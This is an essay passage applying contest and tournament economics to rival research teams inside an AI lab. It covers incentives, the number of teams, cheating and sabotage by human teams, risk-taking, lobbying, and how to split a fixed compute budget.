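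Unequal teams weaken the incentive for both sides. Suppose one team inherited better code and starts 30 points ahead. The contest is less likely to be close, so an extra point is less likely to decide the winner. The relevant density falls 43%, from g(0) to g(30). An extra point is now worth about $5,700 to either team, and in the example above both would cut their effort from 40 points to about 23. The director could subtract 30 points from the stronger team's score, a kind of handicap that Lazear and Rosen analysed. But the director would need to know how unequal the teams are, and a team that expects a handicap has a reason to look weak beforehand.

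### Free-riding and the competition for resources

A team bonus motivates individual members only weakly, because each one shares the reward for extra work with the rest of the team. If ten people split the bonus equally, a member whose extra work saves one point adds $10,000 to the team's expected winnings but keeps $1,000. Each would rather leave the hard work to the other nine, which economists call free-riding. To offset this, the lab would need a spread of about $7.1 million, almost nine times the value of both teams' savings.

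Marino and Zabojnik (2004), in *Internal Competition for Corporate Resources and Incentives in Teams*, found that combining profit sharing with competition for internal resources often solves the free-rider problem if a firm can divide its people into two teams and observe what each produces.

As a simplified example, suppose an extra point is worth $10,000 to the lab, and each team has ten members who share its earnings equally. A member who adds a point then receives $1,000 directly. Suppose the lab also gives more of next year's compute to the team that saves more, which lets that team earn $6.4 million more than the other. Each member's share of that is $640,000, and an extra point raises the chance of getting it by 1.4 percentage points, which is worth about $9,000. The member now gains the full $10,000 from the extra point. The prize costs the lab little because it has to allocate the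 compute anyway.

Dividing people into teams may also sacrifice economies of scale, so Marino and Zabojnik predict that small firms will tend to stay undivided and large ones will tend to split into divisions. A lab with twenty researchers may be too small for the gain in effort to outweigh this loss.

The remedy also depends on the teams being fairly equal. According to *Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, competition for scarce funds is unambiguously beneficial only if divisions have the same financial resources and investment potential. Otherwise it can weaken managers' incentives and reduce the firm's value, even if headquarters gives the money to the best projects. A manager who expects to lose the money anyway has less reason to look for good projects.

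### When winners start the next round ahead

If the prize is next year's budget, this year's winner also gains an advantage in next year's contest. *Motivating over Time* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2012) models a two-round contest in which a competitor's chance of winning each round equals its share of the total effort. Each round has its own prize, and the winner of the first can exert effort more easily in the second.

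Suppose each prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs one. If winning the first round gave no advantage, each team would exert 25 units of effort in each round. Now suppose that winning halves the cost of effort in the second round. Both teams raise their first-round effort to 33 units because they are also competing for that advantage. In the second round, the winner exerts 44 units and the loser 22, slightly less than the 25 it would have exerted otherwise. Total effort over the two rounds rises from 100 to 133, but each team's expected gain after costs falls from 50 to 44.

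The model's support for letting winners keep their advantage as a way to raise effort may not carry over to a lab with a fixed supply of compute. In the model, the advantage makes effort easier for the winner without directly hurting the loser. In such a lab, the winner's extra compute comes from the loser, which widens the gap between them. Clark and colleagues also found that when teams start out unequal, a larger advantage for winners makes a team that is far behind reduce its total effort, while a team that is slightly behind works harder to catch up.

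The loser's position is worse if there is only one prize at the end. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) analysed contests in which teams meet repeatedly and the pattern of wins decides who gets the prize, in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with the same rule for each round, two equal teams each spend 16.4 in the first round. The winner then spends 14.1 in the second and the loser only 4.7, even though only luck decided the first. If the loser wins the second round anyway, which happens a quarter of the time, both spend 25 in the third.

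Adding rounds does not by itself remove the problem. Deng and colleagues show that if the rule counts wins without regard to their order, total effort stays below the value of the prize by at least a fixed proportion, however long the contest. An early lead persists under such a rule and can keep growing. If the prize instead goes to the first team to win a set number of rounds in a row, a single loss wipes out a team's lead, and total effort comes close to the full value of the prize as the required number of wins grows. Randomly resetting the teams to an equal start has a similar effect.

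This gives a director a reason to divide compute equally again from time to time, or at least not to base each year's allocation on a team's whole record. But a budget is a smaller prize if the winner will soon lose it. Teams that fall behind also don't always give up. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) used a related model and found that the laggard can be expected to work harder than the leader at some stage, most likely when it is far behind or the series is nearly over.

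### Contests for a single innovation

In the first example, the lab benefited from both teams' savings. When rival teams work on the same problem, the lab may use only the best result, and its benefit then depends on how good that result is.

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled this as a research tournament. A sponsor cannot observe how much research a firm does, and a court cannot verify how good the resulting innovation is, so a contract for either is hard to enforce. Promising a fixed prize for the best entry avoids both problems, because the sponsor has to pay someone regardless of what it thinks of the results. Researchers inside a lab are in a similar position to Taylor's firms, since they have little legal recourse if a director says their idea fell short.

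Taylor concluded that the sponsor should limit entry because each researcher would do less as the number of contestants rose. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) recommended admitting only the two firms with the lowest research costs. Che and Gale (2003) also found that two firms are best in contests where firms develop an innovation and then name their price. A lone firm has no rival to beat, so adding a second gives it a reason to work. Adding a third makes each of the first two less likely to win, so they spend less. If the third is also less efficient, its more expensive research replaces some of theirs.

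Limiting a contest to two teams also gives up some of the benefit of having more attempts. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) separated this benefit, the parallel-path effect, from the effect of competition on effort. Adding a contestant discourages the others, which lowers the expected quality of each entry, but more contestants are still worthwhile if results vary enough for the parallel-path effect to outweigh the lost effort.

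Korpeoglu (2015) found that this line of theory had overlooked a benefit of competition. More contestants raise the expected performance of the runner-up, so winning requires a better performance. This can make the strongest contestants work harder even while others are discouraged. Data from TopCoder software contests show the same pattern. Korpeoglu concluded that open entry is the best choice more often than earlier work had suggested.

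The bell-curve example shows why the strongest teams can respond differently. When a team is 30 points ahead of a single rival, each extra point of effort raises its chance of winning by only 0.8 percentage points, because it will probably win anyway. With five such rivals, at least one is likely to get lucky and come close, so an extra point raises the strong team's chance by 1.6 percentage points, which doubles its incentive. For a team with no advantage, going from one rival to five reduces the gain from an extra point from 1.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

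Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that when there are many contestants, a penalty for the lowest rank motivates better than a prize for the highest. In a field of twenty, a team that stops working gives up only a one-in-twenty chance of the prize, but it is very likely to come last.

### Two teams or five

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) treats effort as repeated attempts. Each team pays c for an attempt, sees how good the result is, and decides whether to submit it or try again. The teams cannot see each other's results, and the best submission wins a prize W. With N teams and no limit on attempts, each team submits a result only if it is in the top fraction Nc/W of possible results.

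Suppose all N teams hold out for a result above the same minimum. A team that stops with a result exactly at that minimum wins nothing, because every rival will submit something better. For the team to be indifferent between stopping and continuing, another attempt must also gain nothing on average after its cost. An attempt produces an acceptable result with probability p, and an acceptable result wins the prize W with probability 1/N. The expected prize from an attempt, pW/N, must therefore equal its cost c, so p = Nc/W.

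If the prize is 100 and each attempt costs 1, two competing teams will each hold out for a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 attempts on average, while five teams will each accept anything in the top 5%, which takes 20. Total spending averages 100 in both cases, the full value of the prize. This holds whether results follow a bell curve or have a thick upper tail, because a team only has to beat its rivals and gets nothing extra for a wide margin.

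The lab gets a better result from two teams than from five, although it pays for the same number of attempts. The better of two results from the top 2% falls on average at the 99.33rd percentile of all possible results, whereas the best of five from the top 5% falls at the 99.17th. Five teams keep working until each has an acceptable result, but the lab uses only one. Two teams produce fewer unused results and can be more selective. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that with unlimited attempts, two is the best number of teams whatever the distribution of results, provided the sponsor sets the best prize for each number of teams.

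A lab that needs the result soon may still prefer five teams. If each team makes one attempt a week, the last team finishes after about 75 weeks on average when there are two teams, and after about 45 when there are five. The model does not account for delay, which was enough to justify a third prototype in Nelson's fighter example.

A deadline changes the answer more directly by limiting how many attempts a team can make. If each team has time for only ten, two teams can make 20 and five can make 50. When every team uses all its attempts, the extra 30 raise the expected best result by 3% for uniformly distributed results, 25% for exponential results and 58% for the same Pareto distribution as before. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that more than two teams are best when attempts are limited and the distribution of results has a thick enough tail.

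The limit also changes how teams react to more rivals. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found a mistake in Taylor's paper, which stated that teams always become less selective as more enter. The table below, calculated from Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equations with the same prize and cost, shows which results a team would accept before its attempts run out. Teams with a limit can go back to an earlier result.

| Number of teams | Unlimited attempts | At most ten attempts |
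|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top 2% | Top 5.0% |
| 3 | Top 3% | Top 3.9% |
| 5 | Top 5% | Top 3.2% |
| 10 | Top 10% | Top 3.5% |
| 20 | Top 20% | Top 17% |

With only ten attempts, two teams competing for a prize of 100 spend about 16 between them. Each can settle for a fairly good result because its rival may run out of time without finding one. Adding teams makes settling riskier, so up to a point every team becomes more selective. With twenty teams, each team's chance of winning is so small that further attempts are hardly worth their cost. Taylor's derivation included the smaller chance of winning but left out the greater risk of settling. Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor (2026) independently found the same omission.

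Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider managers who each run a team of searchers and compete for a prize. Suppose two managers with ten researchers each compete for a prize of 100, and each manager decides what counts as good enough and pays for the team's attempts. The managers accept anything in the top 38% and spend about 53 in total. If the twenty researchers competed individually, they would accept only the top 20% and spend the full 100. The managers spend less because neither wants to pay for one researcher to outdo another on the same team.

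A consolation prize also reduces search. If the lab gives 70 of the 100 to the winning team and 30 to the losing team, total spending with unlimited attempts falls from 100 to 40, the difference between the two prizes.

### A standard that even the winner must meet

A lab can withhold the prize from the best team if its result falls below a minimum standard. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, find that if luck has a single most likely value, the standard that produces the most effort is the most likely level of performance. The standard then works like an additional competitor of ordinary quality. A team whose rival is doing badly still has a reason to work, because it could miss the standard.

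In the example with two equal teams, suppose the loser gets nothing and the lab sets the standard at the performance it expects from each. An extra point of effort then raises a team's chance of receiving the prize by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 without a standard. The lab must be willing to withhold the prize, because both teams will miss the standard a quarter of the time. In 2004 DARPA, the American military research agency, offered a prize for the fastest driverless car to complete a 142-mile course, but nobody won because the best car travelled only 7.32 miles.

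Whether the winner should take the whole prize depends on how likely extreme luck is. When luck follows a distribution with light tails, such as the bell curve, Drugov and colleagues find that a single prize for the best qualifying team produces the most effort. When the tails are thick, as in the Pareto distribution, they recommend giving an equal share to every team that meets the standard, which removes the competition altogether, because the top team has usually been so lucky that a little more effort by anyone would not have changed the result. Thick tails can therefore justify running more teams while making it a mistake to reward only the winner.

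These results assume that the organizer has a fixed prize budget and gains nothing by keeping it. If it can use the money elsewhere, the best standard is higher. Nalebuff and Stiglitz proposed a related rule under which a team must win by a clear margin, and closer results count as ties. For people who dislike risk, this usually works better than a simple contest because it keeps much of the incentive while making it less likely that someone loses the prize through luck alone.

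### Announcing results along the way

The director also has to decide whether to tell one team that the other has succeeded. Halac, Kartik and Liu studied this question in 2017 for contests in which nobody knows whether the innovation is possible. They found that announcing successes and giving the winner the whole prize is not always the best design. Halac told Columbia Business School that most people assume it is, because each team then knows that nobody has already won and that it will get the full prize if it succeeds. But under this policy, if neither team has reported a success after a year, both have more reason to think that the task cannot be done.

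Suppose two teams can work on a task that has a 50% chance of being possible. If it is possible, a team that works on it for a year has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the other team. The prize is $1 million, and a year's work costs each team $90,000.

If the lab announces successes and neither team succeeds in the first year, each team puts the chance that the task is possible at 20%. Another year's work would earn each team $75,000 on average, allowing for a split prize if both succeed, so both give up. If the lab announces nothing, a team that has failed knows only about its own failure and puts the chance at 33%. But under a winner-take-all rule, its rival may already have won, which lowers the expected reward to about $63,000.

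Now suppose the lab keeps successes secret until the end of the second year and then divides the prize equally among the teams that succeeded. A second year's work is then worth about $104,000 to a team that has failed, so the team will continue. The chance that at least one team succeeds within two years rises from 37.5% to about 47%. The team isn't discouraged by its rival's failure because it doesn't learn of it, and it can still earn a share of the prize if it succeeds second. If everyone knew the task was possible, announcing successes and paying only the winner would give the stronger incentive in the second year.

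Such a sponsor may not mind if secrecy leads to duplicated work, but an organization that owns both teams has to pay for it. A team that doesn't know the other has already solved a problem may spend another year on it.

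## Why rivals cut corners, sabotage and gamble: the models

In most of the tournament models above, a team can raise its rank only by doing more of the work the director wants. Real teams can also skip work that nobody measures, hinder a rival, or gamble on an approach that is unlikely to work. These problems arise when an organization rewards only part of what it wants.

### Rewarding part of a job

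*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her classes the answers.

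Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that paying no bonus is sometimes best. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without care is worthless. The builder is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, has no reason to prefer speed to care, and will therefore divide the day as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops taking care.

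A team that has to make a language model cheaper and test its safety is in a similar position if the lab ranks teams only by cost. A rival may pull ahead while the team spends time on safety testing.

The result is this extreme because the two tasks compete for the same hours and the worker has no preference between them. Engineers who care about safety would keep doing some testing. Work on one task may also help with the other, for example if finding out why a model fails shows the team which parts it can remove. In that case, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a larger bonus for the measured task, because the bonus encourages both.

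They also suggest that the employer give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone on steadier pay. A lab could let teams compete on cost and have a group outside the contest test the results. This only helps with safety work that outsiders can do. If a team has to build safety in from the start, a later test may reveal a flaw but won't fix it.

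### A tournament with a shortcut

A small extension of the two-team tournament shows how the size of the prize affects corner-cutting. It is an illustration, not a published model. Each team's measured output is its effort e, plus its shortcut s, plus noise. Effort reduces the team's payoff by e²/2. The shortcut reduces it by s²/2, for the trouble of arranging it, plus an expected penalty of P per unit of shortcut. P is the chance that the lab detects a unit, multiplied by the punishment for it.

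As in the basic tournament between equal teams, one more unit of measured output is worth gW to a team, where W is the prize spread and g is the density at zero of the difference in noise. A unit gained by a shortcut is worth as much as one gained by effort, so:

e = gW and s = gW − P, or s = 0 if P is larger than gW.

If noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 for each team, g is 0.282. The table uses an expected penalty of 0.2.

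| Prize spread W | Effort e | Shortcut s | Shortcut as a share of e + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 39% |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 45% |

Doubling the spread from 2 to 4 doubles effort but makes the shortcut about 2.5 times as large, because the prize grows while the penalty stays the same. The shortcuts don't help either team, since they cancel out and each team still wins half the time.

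Below a spread of about 0.71, nobody takes a shortcut, so a lab that has seen none in small contests can't assume that a large one will be free of them. To keep the shortcut at 0.36 when the spread doubles from 2 to 4, the lab has to raise the expected penalty from 0.2 to 0.76, nearly four times as much. A more precise benchmark raises g, which encourages shortcuts just as a larger prize does, unless the benchmark also detects them.

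The best prize spread depends on how much harm shortcuts do. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 to the lab, which covers the teams' costs and keeps any fines. If shortcuts were impossible, the best spread would be about 3.5. If each unit of shortcut does harm of 0.5, the best spread is about 1.2. If the harm per unit is more than 0.8, the lab should offer only 0.71, the largest spread that causes no shortcuts.

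### Gaming a benchmark

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, view large prizes more favourably. They model contests such as those on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the machine-learning model with the best score. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, such as designing a new algorithm, and "mechanistic" work, such as trying many settings and keeping whichever scores highest. Both raise the score, but the organizer values only the creative work. Skilled contestants gain more from creative work than others do, but no more from mechanistic work.

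A good score also benefits a contestant apart from the prize, for instance by improving their reputation. Qiu and colleagues calculate what a person would do for that benefit alone, and define performance manipulation as the extra mechanistic work that the contest adds. In the model, only less skilled contestants do this extra work.

They find that concentrating rewards on the top ranks reduces the problem, because it draws more creative effort from everyone. A larger prize also raises real effort in the shortcut example, but each skipped safety test may do harm, whereas mechanistic work is only useless to the organizer. A lab might therefore want a larger prize if it mainly worries that teams will spend their time tuning settings, and a smaller one if it fears that they will skip tests.

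Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 Kaggle scripts. More able contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort but about the same mechanistic effort, which fits the theoretical model's account of skill. But all the scripts came from contests, so the comparison cannot show how much of the mechanistic work was due to competition.

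The contests also took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the model, once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, even the best contestants give up creative work, and scores no longer show who is skilled.

### Inspections and penalties

A lab that can make only a few inspections has to decide how to use them. Gilpatric (2011), in *Cheating in contests*, compared auditing two contestants independently with auditing either both or neither. According to Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, he found that auditing both or neither deters cheating better.

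An example shows one reason. Suppose cheating against an honest rival raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, unless the lab catches the team. The lab audits each team with probability 25%, and an audit always detects cheating. A team caught cheating forfeits the prize to the other team, but if both are caught, neither gets it. Each team's chance of the prize is then as follows.

| The team's choice | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
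|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 50% | 44% |
| Cheat, with independent audits | 56% | 47% |
| Cheat, with audits of both or neither | 56% | 38% |

If the lab audits each team independently, cheating is better whatever the rival does, so both teams cheat. If it audits either both teams or neither, with the same number of audits on average, honesty is better against a rival who cheats, and in equilibrium each team cheats half the time. Independent audits encourage cheating because a team that cheats can escape an audit and win the prize when its rival fails one. Under joint audits, only an honest team can benefit from its rival's failure.

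*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* points out that the gain from cheating depends on what rivals do, so the same rules may support both an honest equilibrium and one in which teams cheat and expect their rivals to cheat. It finds that this is less of a problem when the prize goes to the best performer who did not cheat.

*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010) finds that when one team starts ahead, the leader has more incentive to cheat if audits are rare, and the trailing team has more if they are common. Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead, cheating adds 30 points, and luck has a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier bonus example. If audits are so rare that each team expects the other to cheat, cheating raises the leader's chance of winning by 36 percentage points, because it protects the lead, but the trailing team's by only 13. If each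 expects the other to be honest, cheating raises the leader's chance by 13 percentage points and the trailing team's by 36. The leader also has more to lose from frequent audits, because failing one would forfeit its better chance of winning honestly. The study concludes that a lab can deter all cheating more efficiently by basing audits on the teams' initial position or final rank than by auditing everyone equally.

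*Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* shows that prohibiting all misconduct does not necessarily minimise it in a contest between two rivals. A lab might do better to allow small departures from its testing procedure and concentrate on preventing serious ones.

The person who benefits from a shortcut may also not be the one punished for it. A manager might press engineers to skip a test, share the credit if the team wins, and let them take the blame if the lab finds out. In Wu and Bayer's model, each team consists of a contestant who does the work and a manager who does not, and each person's preference has an equal chance of deciding whether the team cheats. Under joint liability, the manager pays part of the fine.

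Suppose the contestant and manager share their team's winnings equally, the total prize is 100, and cheating doubles the value of effort. Against an honest rival, cheating gains the contestant 9.7 and the manager 8.3. If the contestant alone faces an expected fine of 12, the contestant prefers to be honest but the manager still prefers to cheat, so the team cheats half the time. If they split the fine, each expects to pay 6, and both prefer to cheat. Splitting an expected fine of 20 deters both, because each expects to pay 10, which is more than either gains by cheating. In Wu and Bayer's experiment, splitting a low fine did not increase cheating, so joint liability may be safer than their theory suggests.

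Teams that will compete again have more to lose if they are caught taking shortcuts. In the shortcut example with a spread of 2, each contest is worth about 0.84 to an honest team, which is half the prize minus the cost of effort. Suppose the team expects ten more contests, and each unit of shortcut carries a 5% chance that the lab will discover it and exclude the team from all of them. That adds about 0.42 to the expected penalty. The total of 0.62 is enough to stop the shortcuts, but it would not be if the lab doubled the spread to 4. Reputation is also a weak deterrent if people expect to leave before anyone discovers what they skipped.

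A rival may be a better inspector than the director, because it understands the work and has a reason to look. If team A can prove that team B's cost figure depends on a skipped test, and B then forfeits, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%. A's expected gain is half the prize, so a larger prize strengthens the incentive to expose shortcuts as well as the incentive to take them. This works only if A has access to B's results and someone independent judges the accusation. If both teams have skipped the test, each may prefer to keep quiet.

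### Sabotage and withheld help

*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) offers an explanation for why personnel managers often want fairly equal pay. Managers say it reduces disharmony, but better workers might resent it. Lazear argued that when rewards depend on comparisons, people can gain by being uncooperative, and a smaller gap between winners and losers reduces that gain. He concluded that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient among the people an employer compares with one another.

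Sabotage can cancel the entire benefit of a larger prize. Suppose the teams in the shortcut example cannot take shortcuts, but can lower each other's output at the same cost. Once the spread exceeds 0.71, each team exerts effort gW and sabotages its rival by gW − P. Apart from noise, a team's output is its effort minus its rival's sabotage, which equals P, or 0.2. A larger prize therefore makes both teams work harder and sabotage each other more, but adds nothing to output.

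Withholding help is probably the most tempting kind of sabotage in research, because it saves the team time and the director can rarely prove it. Chowdhury and Gürtler's review *Sabotage in Contests* (2015) gives the example of Microsoft, where employees withheld information from colleagues to stop them getting ahead when the company ranked staff against each other. It also cites Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian employees, which found that people helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance.

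When there are three or more rivals, the strongest is usually the main target of sabotage. If team A expects team C to beat everyone else, damaging team B doesn't improve A's chance of winning. The best people may therefore stay out of the contest to avoid being targeted. In a contest between teams whose members depend on each other's work, however, a rival may do the most damage by sabotaging a team's weakest member.

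Ishida's *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (2006) shows why a strong competitor may be a target of sabotage even when there are only two competitors. Suppose a strong team produces 35 if it works and 15 if it doesn't, while a weak team produces 15 if it works and 5 if it doesn't. Sabotage cancels the effect of the other side's work. The weak team can narrow the gap by 10 if it works, or by 20 if it sabotages the strong team.

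If the contest has two rounds, the strong team has a reason to hide its strength by doing badly in the first. Ishida proves that, under plausible conditions, no division of the prize between the rounds makes both teams work in both rounds without sabotage. If the lab puts most of the prize on the first round, strong teams work throughout, but weak ones may give up in the second. If it puts most on the second, weak teams work throughout, but strong ones may hold back in the first. Ishida thinks early prizes suit work that benefits from varied contributions, such as software, and late prizes suit work that needs uniform care.

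A handicap can restore effort when teams are unequal, but it may also increase sabotage, because it makes the contest closer and damage to a rival more likely to change the winner. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that jockeys in British horse racing are more likely to obstruct other horses in handicap races, where better horses carry extra weight.

### Gambling when behind

Lazear and Rosen left out the choice of risk, which matters especially when one team is ahead. In the earlier example, suppose effort is fixed and each team's luck has a standard deviation of 20 points. A team that is 30 points behind then has a 14% chance of winning. Switching to an approach with the same average result but a standard deviation of 40 points raises its chance to 25%, and the switch would still help if the average result were up to 17 points worse. The leader benefits from less risk. If the trailing team keeps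 its original approach, the leader can cut that team's chance from 14% to 9% by choosing an approach with a standard deviation of 10 points.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modeled a race with no fixed end and found conditions under which the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, found the same pattern among patient competitors when one is far enough ahead, but also gave a condition under which both take risks.

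A team can also gamble by choosing a different approach from the leader. In the example, if both teams use the same approach and their luck has a correlation of 0.75, the trailing team has less than a 2% chance of catching up. Switching to an independent approach raises that chance to about 8%, even if the approach is 10 points worse on average. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the laggard chooses a less promising path for this reason, and the leader's advantage tends to grow. Dasgupta and Maskin found that rivals choose projects that are too similar, but a team that has fallen behind has a reason to choose a different one.

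The trailing team's gamble may help the lab if the lab uses only the better result. When both teams have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trailing team raises the expected best result 2.1 points above the leader's expected result. Taking the riskier approach with the same average increases that gain to 6.7 points. The lab gains nothing from the extra risk if it needs both teams' results, and it may lose a great deal if the team gambles with safety, which the ranking leaves out.

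Evenly matched teams may gamble for a different reason. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that contestants who can choose both risk and effort take too much risk and work too little. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) attributes this to both rivals wanting effort to matter less, so that they can work less. If both teams in the bonus example raise their standard deviation from 20 to 40 points, each cuts its effort from 40 points to 20, saving $150,000 worth of work, and still wins half the time. Overconfident teams may take less risk, because each believes it is the favourite and wants luck to matter less.

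Hvide's remedy for risk-taking is to give the top prize to the most moderate result. That might suit fund managers, but a research lab usually wants an exceptional result. Risk-taking also makes winning a poorer guide to ability, which matters if the prize is a promotion. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) concludes that an organizer who cares only about selecting the best people may therefore want less competition.

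Internal rivalry can also make research too cautious. Fosfuri and Rønde (2009), in *Leveraging resistance to change and the skunk works model of innovation*, model a research department that proposes a new technology and a production department that would have to adapt to it. The production department tries to keep the old technology by improving it. This happened at the chemical company DuPont in the 1950s, when production engineers improved nylon for car tyres so much that managers shelved the polyester that researchers were promoting. Such rivalry can raise effort on both sides, and in the model, firms do better when the departments are fairly evenly matched. But the researchers may choose a small improvement to avoid a fight over a radical one. Fosfuri and Rønde propose isolating the research team from the rest of the company until it has results to show.

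### Lobbying for the budget

Shortly before a director chooses between two technologies, the teams can do little more to improve them. Fosfuri and Rønde point out that departments then turn to presenting their work well and flattering the decision-makers, which economists call influence activity. If lobbying worked like effort in Clark and colleagues' model, two equal teams competing for a budget worth 100 would each spend 25 on lobbying. Together they would spend half the budget's value, and each would still have the same 50% chance of winning as without lobbying.

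Lobbying and exaggerating produce nothing the lab can use, unlike research effort, so the discouragement effect of sabotage helps the lab. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that colleagues may sabotage someone who keeps lobbying for promotion, and that the firm gains if this makes the person stop. The lab also gains when a rival exposes an exaggerated claim, because the director learns that the claim was false.

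Some lobbying is informative. Fosfuri and Rønde describe a 1995 model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a sales department wants many products and a production department wants long runs of a few. Each department reveals useful information about costs to defend its position. A lab director could keep much of that benefit and limit the waste by letting each team submit one written case and one reply to its rival.

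## What the models predict for teams inside one AI lab

An AI lab runs many small experiments and a few very large training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in one lab's logs for the speech model Moshi, where design and tuning used 71% of the compute and training the final models used less than 4%. Experiments cost more in total, but a lab can try many approaches on a small scale for the price of one final run. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million in 2024, so having a second team repeat them as insurance would have been expensive.

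The lab can't quickly buy much more compute, so over a few months, one team's extra compute mostly comes from another team. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives examples of very large data centres that take two to five years to build. The director can move compute between small experiments within days, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted work on one class of models in August 2026. Pre-training, the long first phase of building a large model, is less flexible because it needs months of planning and dedicated hardware, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

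Teams in a lab also share code, staff and ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers "integrate winning ideas into a core training run". Two successful teams may therefore both contribute to the product, whereas the air force in Nelson's example needed only one fighter. Teams are easy to rank by benchmark scores but harder to rank by safety work, because when a team's tests find nothing dangerous, the model may be safe or the tests may be poor.

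Finally, the losers can leave, which limits the prize spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip and researchers changing employers among the ways that ideas reach labs with less compute. In the earlier bonus example, the winning team received about $754,000 and the losing team $46,000. If a competitor would pay the losers $300,000 to join it, winning would be worth only $454,000 more than losing, and each team would cut its effort from 40 points to about 26. The lab could not restore the incentive by paying losers less, because they would take the competitor's offer anyway.

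### Splitting a fixed compute budget

Whether four teams make discoveries faster than one depends on how much a team slows down when it has less compute. A simple calculation, not taken from the literature, illustrates this. Suppose a team with compute C makes discoveries at a rate proportional to Cᵃ. The lab divides that compute equally among n teams, each working on a different approach, and all the approaches are viable and independent. Each team then makes discoveries at a rate proportional to (C/n)ᵃ. The lab's total rate is proportional to n(C/n)ᵃ = n¹⁻ᵃCᵃ, which is n¹⁻ᵃ times the rate of one team with all the compute.

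| Value of a | Two teams | Four teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |

If discoveries arrive at random and one team would take an average of a year to make the first, four teams would take an average of six months when a is 0.5, a year when a is 1, and two years when a is 1.5.

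The exponent a is below 1 when something other than compute holds a team back. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, guesses that giving a lab's most valuable team all of the lab's compute instead of a fifth would speed that team up only about 1.5 times, because the processors would sit idle or do unimportant work while the team wrote code. This implies that a is about 0.25. At that value, five equally productive teams with a fifth of the compute each would make discoveries 3.3 times as fast as one team with all of it. Denain and Wu also mention that experiments leave processors idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs, and another team could use that time.

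The exponent is above 1 when a team learns little from a small attempt. Four models a quarter of the intended size may not show whether a method works at full size, even if every team does its job well. For short experiments, the lab can avoid this loss by letting the teams take turns with the whole cluster, but that is much less practical when a single training run lasts for months.

The calculation assumes that each of the four teams has as many people as the single team had, but the director with twenty researchers has to divide them too. If a team's rate is also proportional to its number of researchers to the power b, splitting both people and compute among n teams multiplies the total rate by n¹⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.3, four teams of five would be about 1.3 times as fast as one team of twenty. If the exponents added up to 1, the four teams would be no faster. The exponents do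 add up to 1 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where doubling both compute and labour doubles a firm's research effort before any penalty for working in parallel.

In practice, an approach may also be a dead end, which gives the lab a reason to try several even when a is 1. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being viable, and a team with all the compute would need a year on average to succeed with a viable one. After three years, a single team that stuck to one approach would have a 48% chance of having succeeded. Four teams working on different approaches, each with a quarter of the compute, would have a 71% chance. A single team with all the compute would also reach 71% if it spent nine months on each of the four approaches. So when a is 1, the advantage of separate teams is that the lab doesn't have to persuade a team to drop its favourite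 approach on schedule.

These calculations favour rival teams early in a project, when tests are small, coding takes much of the time and nobody knows which idea is best. As the tests grow, the lab should keep fewer approaches. In the earlier example, where a success is worth $20 million and each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, the best number of attempts falls from five to one if the cost per attempt rises from $1 million to $5 million. For the final training run, the calculations favour a single team. A second team can still be useful then if it looks for faults in the first team's plan, but it should not have half the processors.

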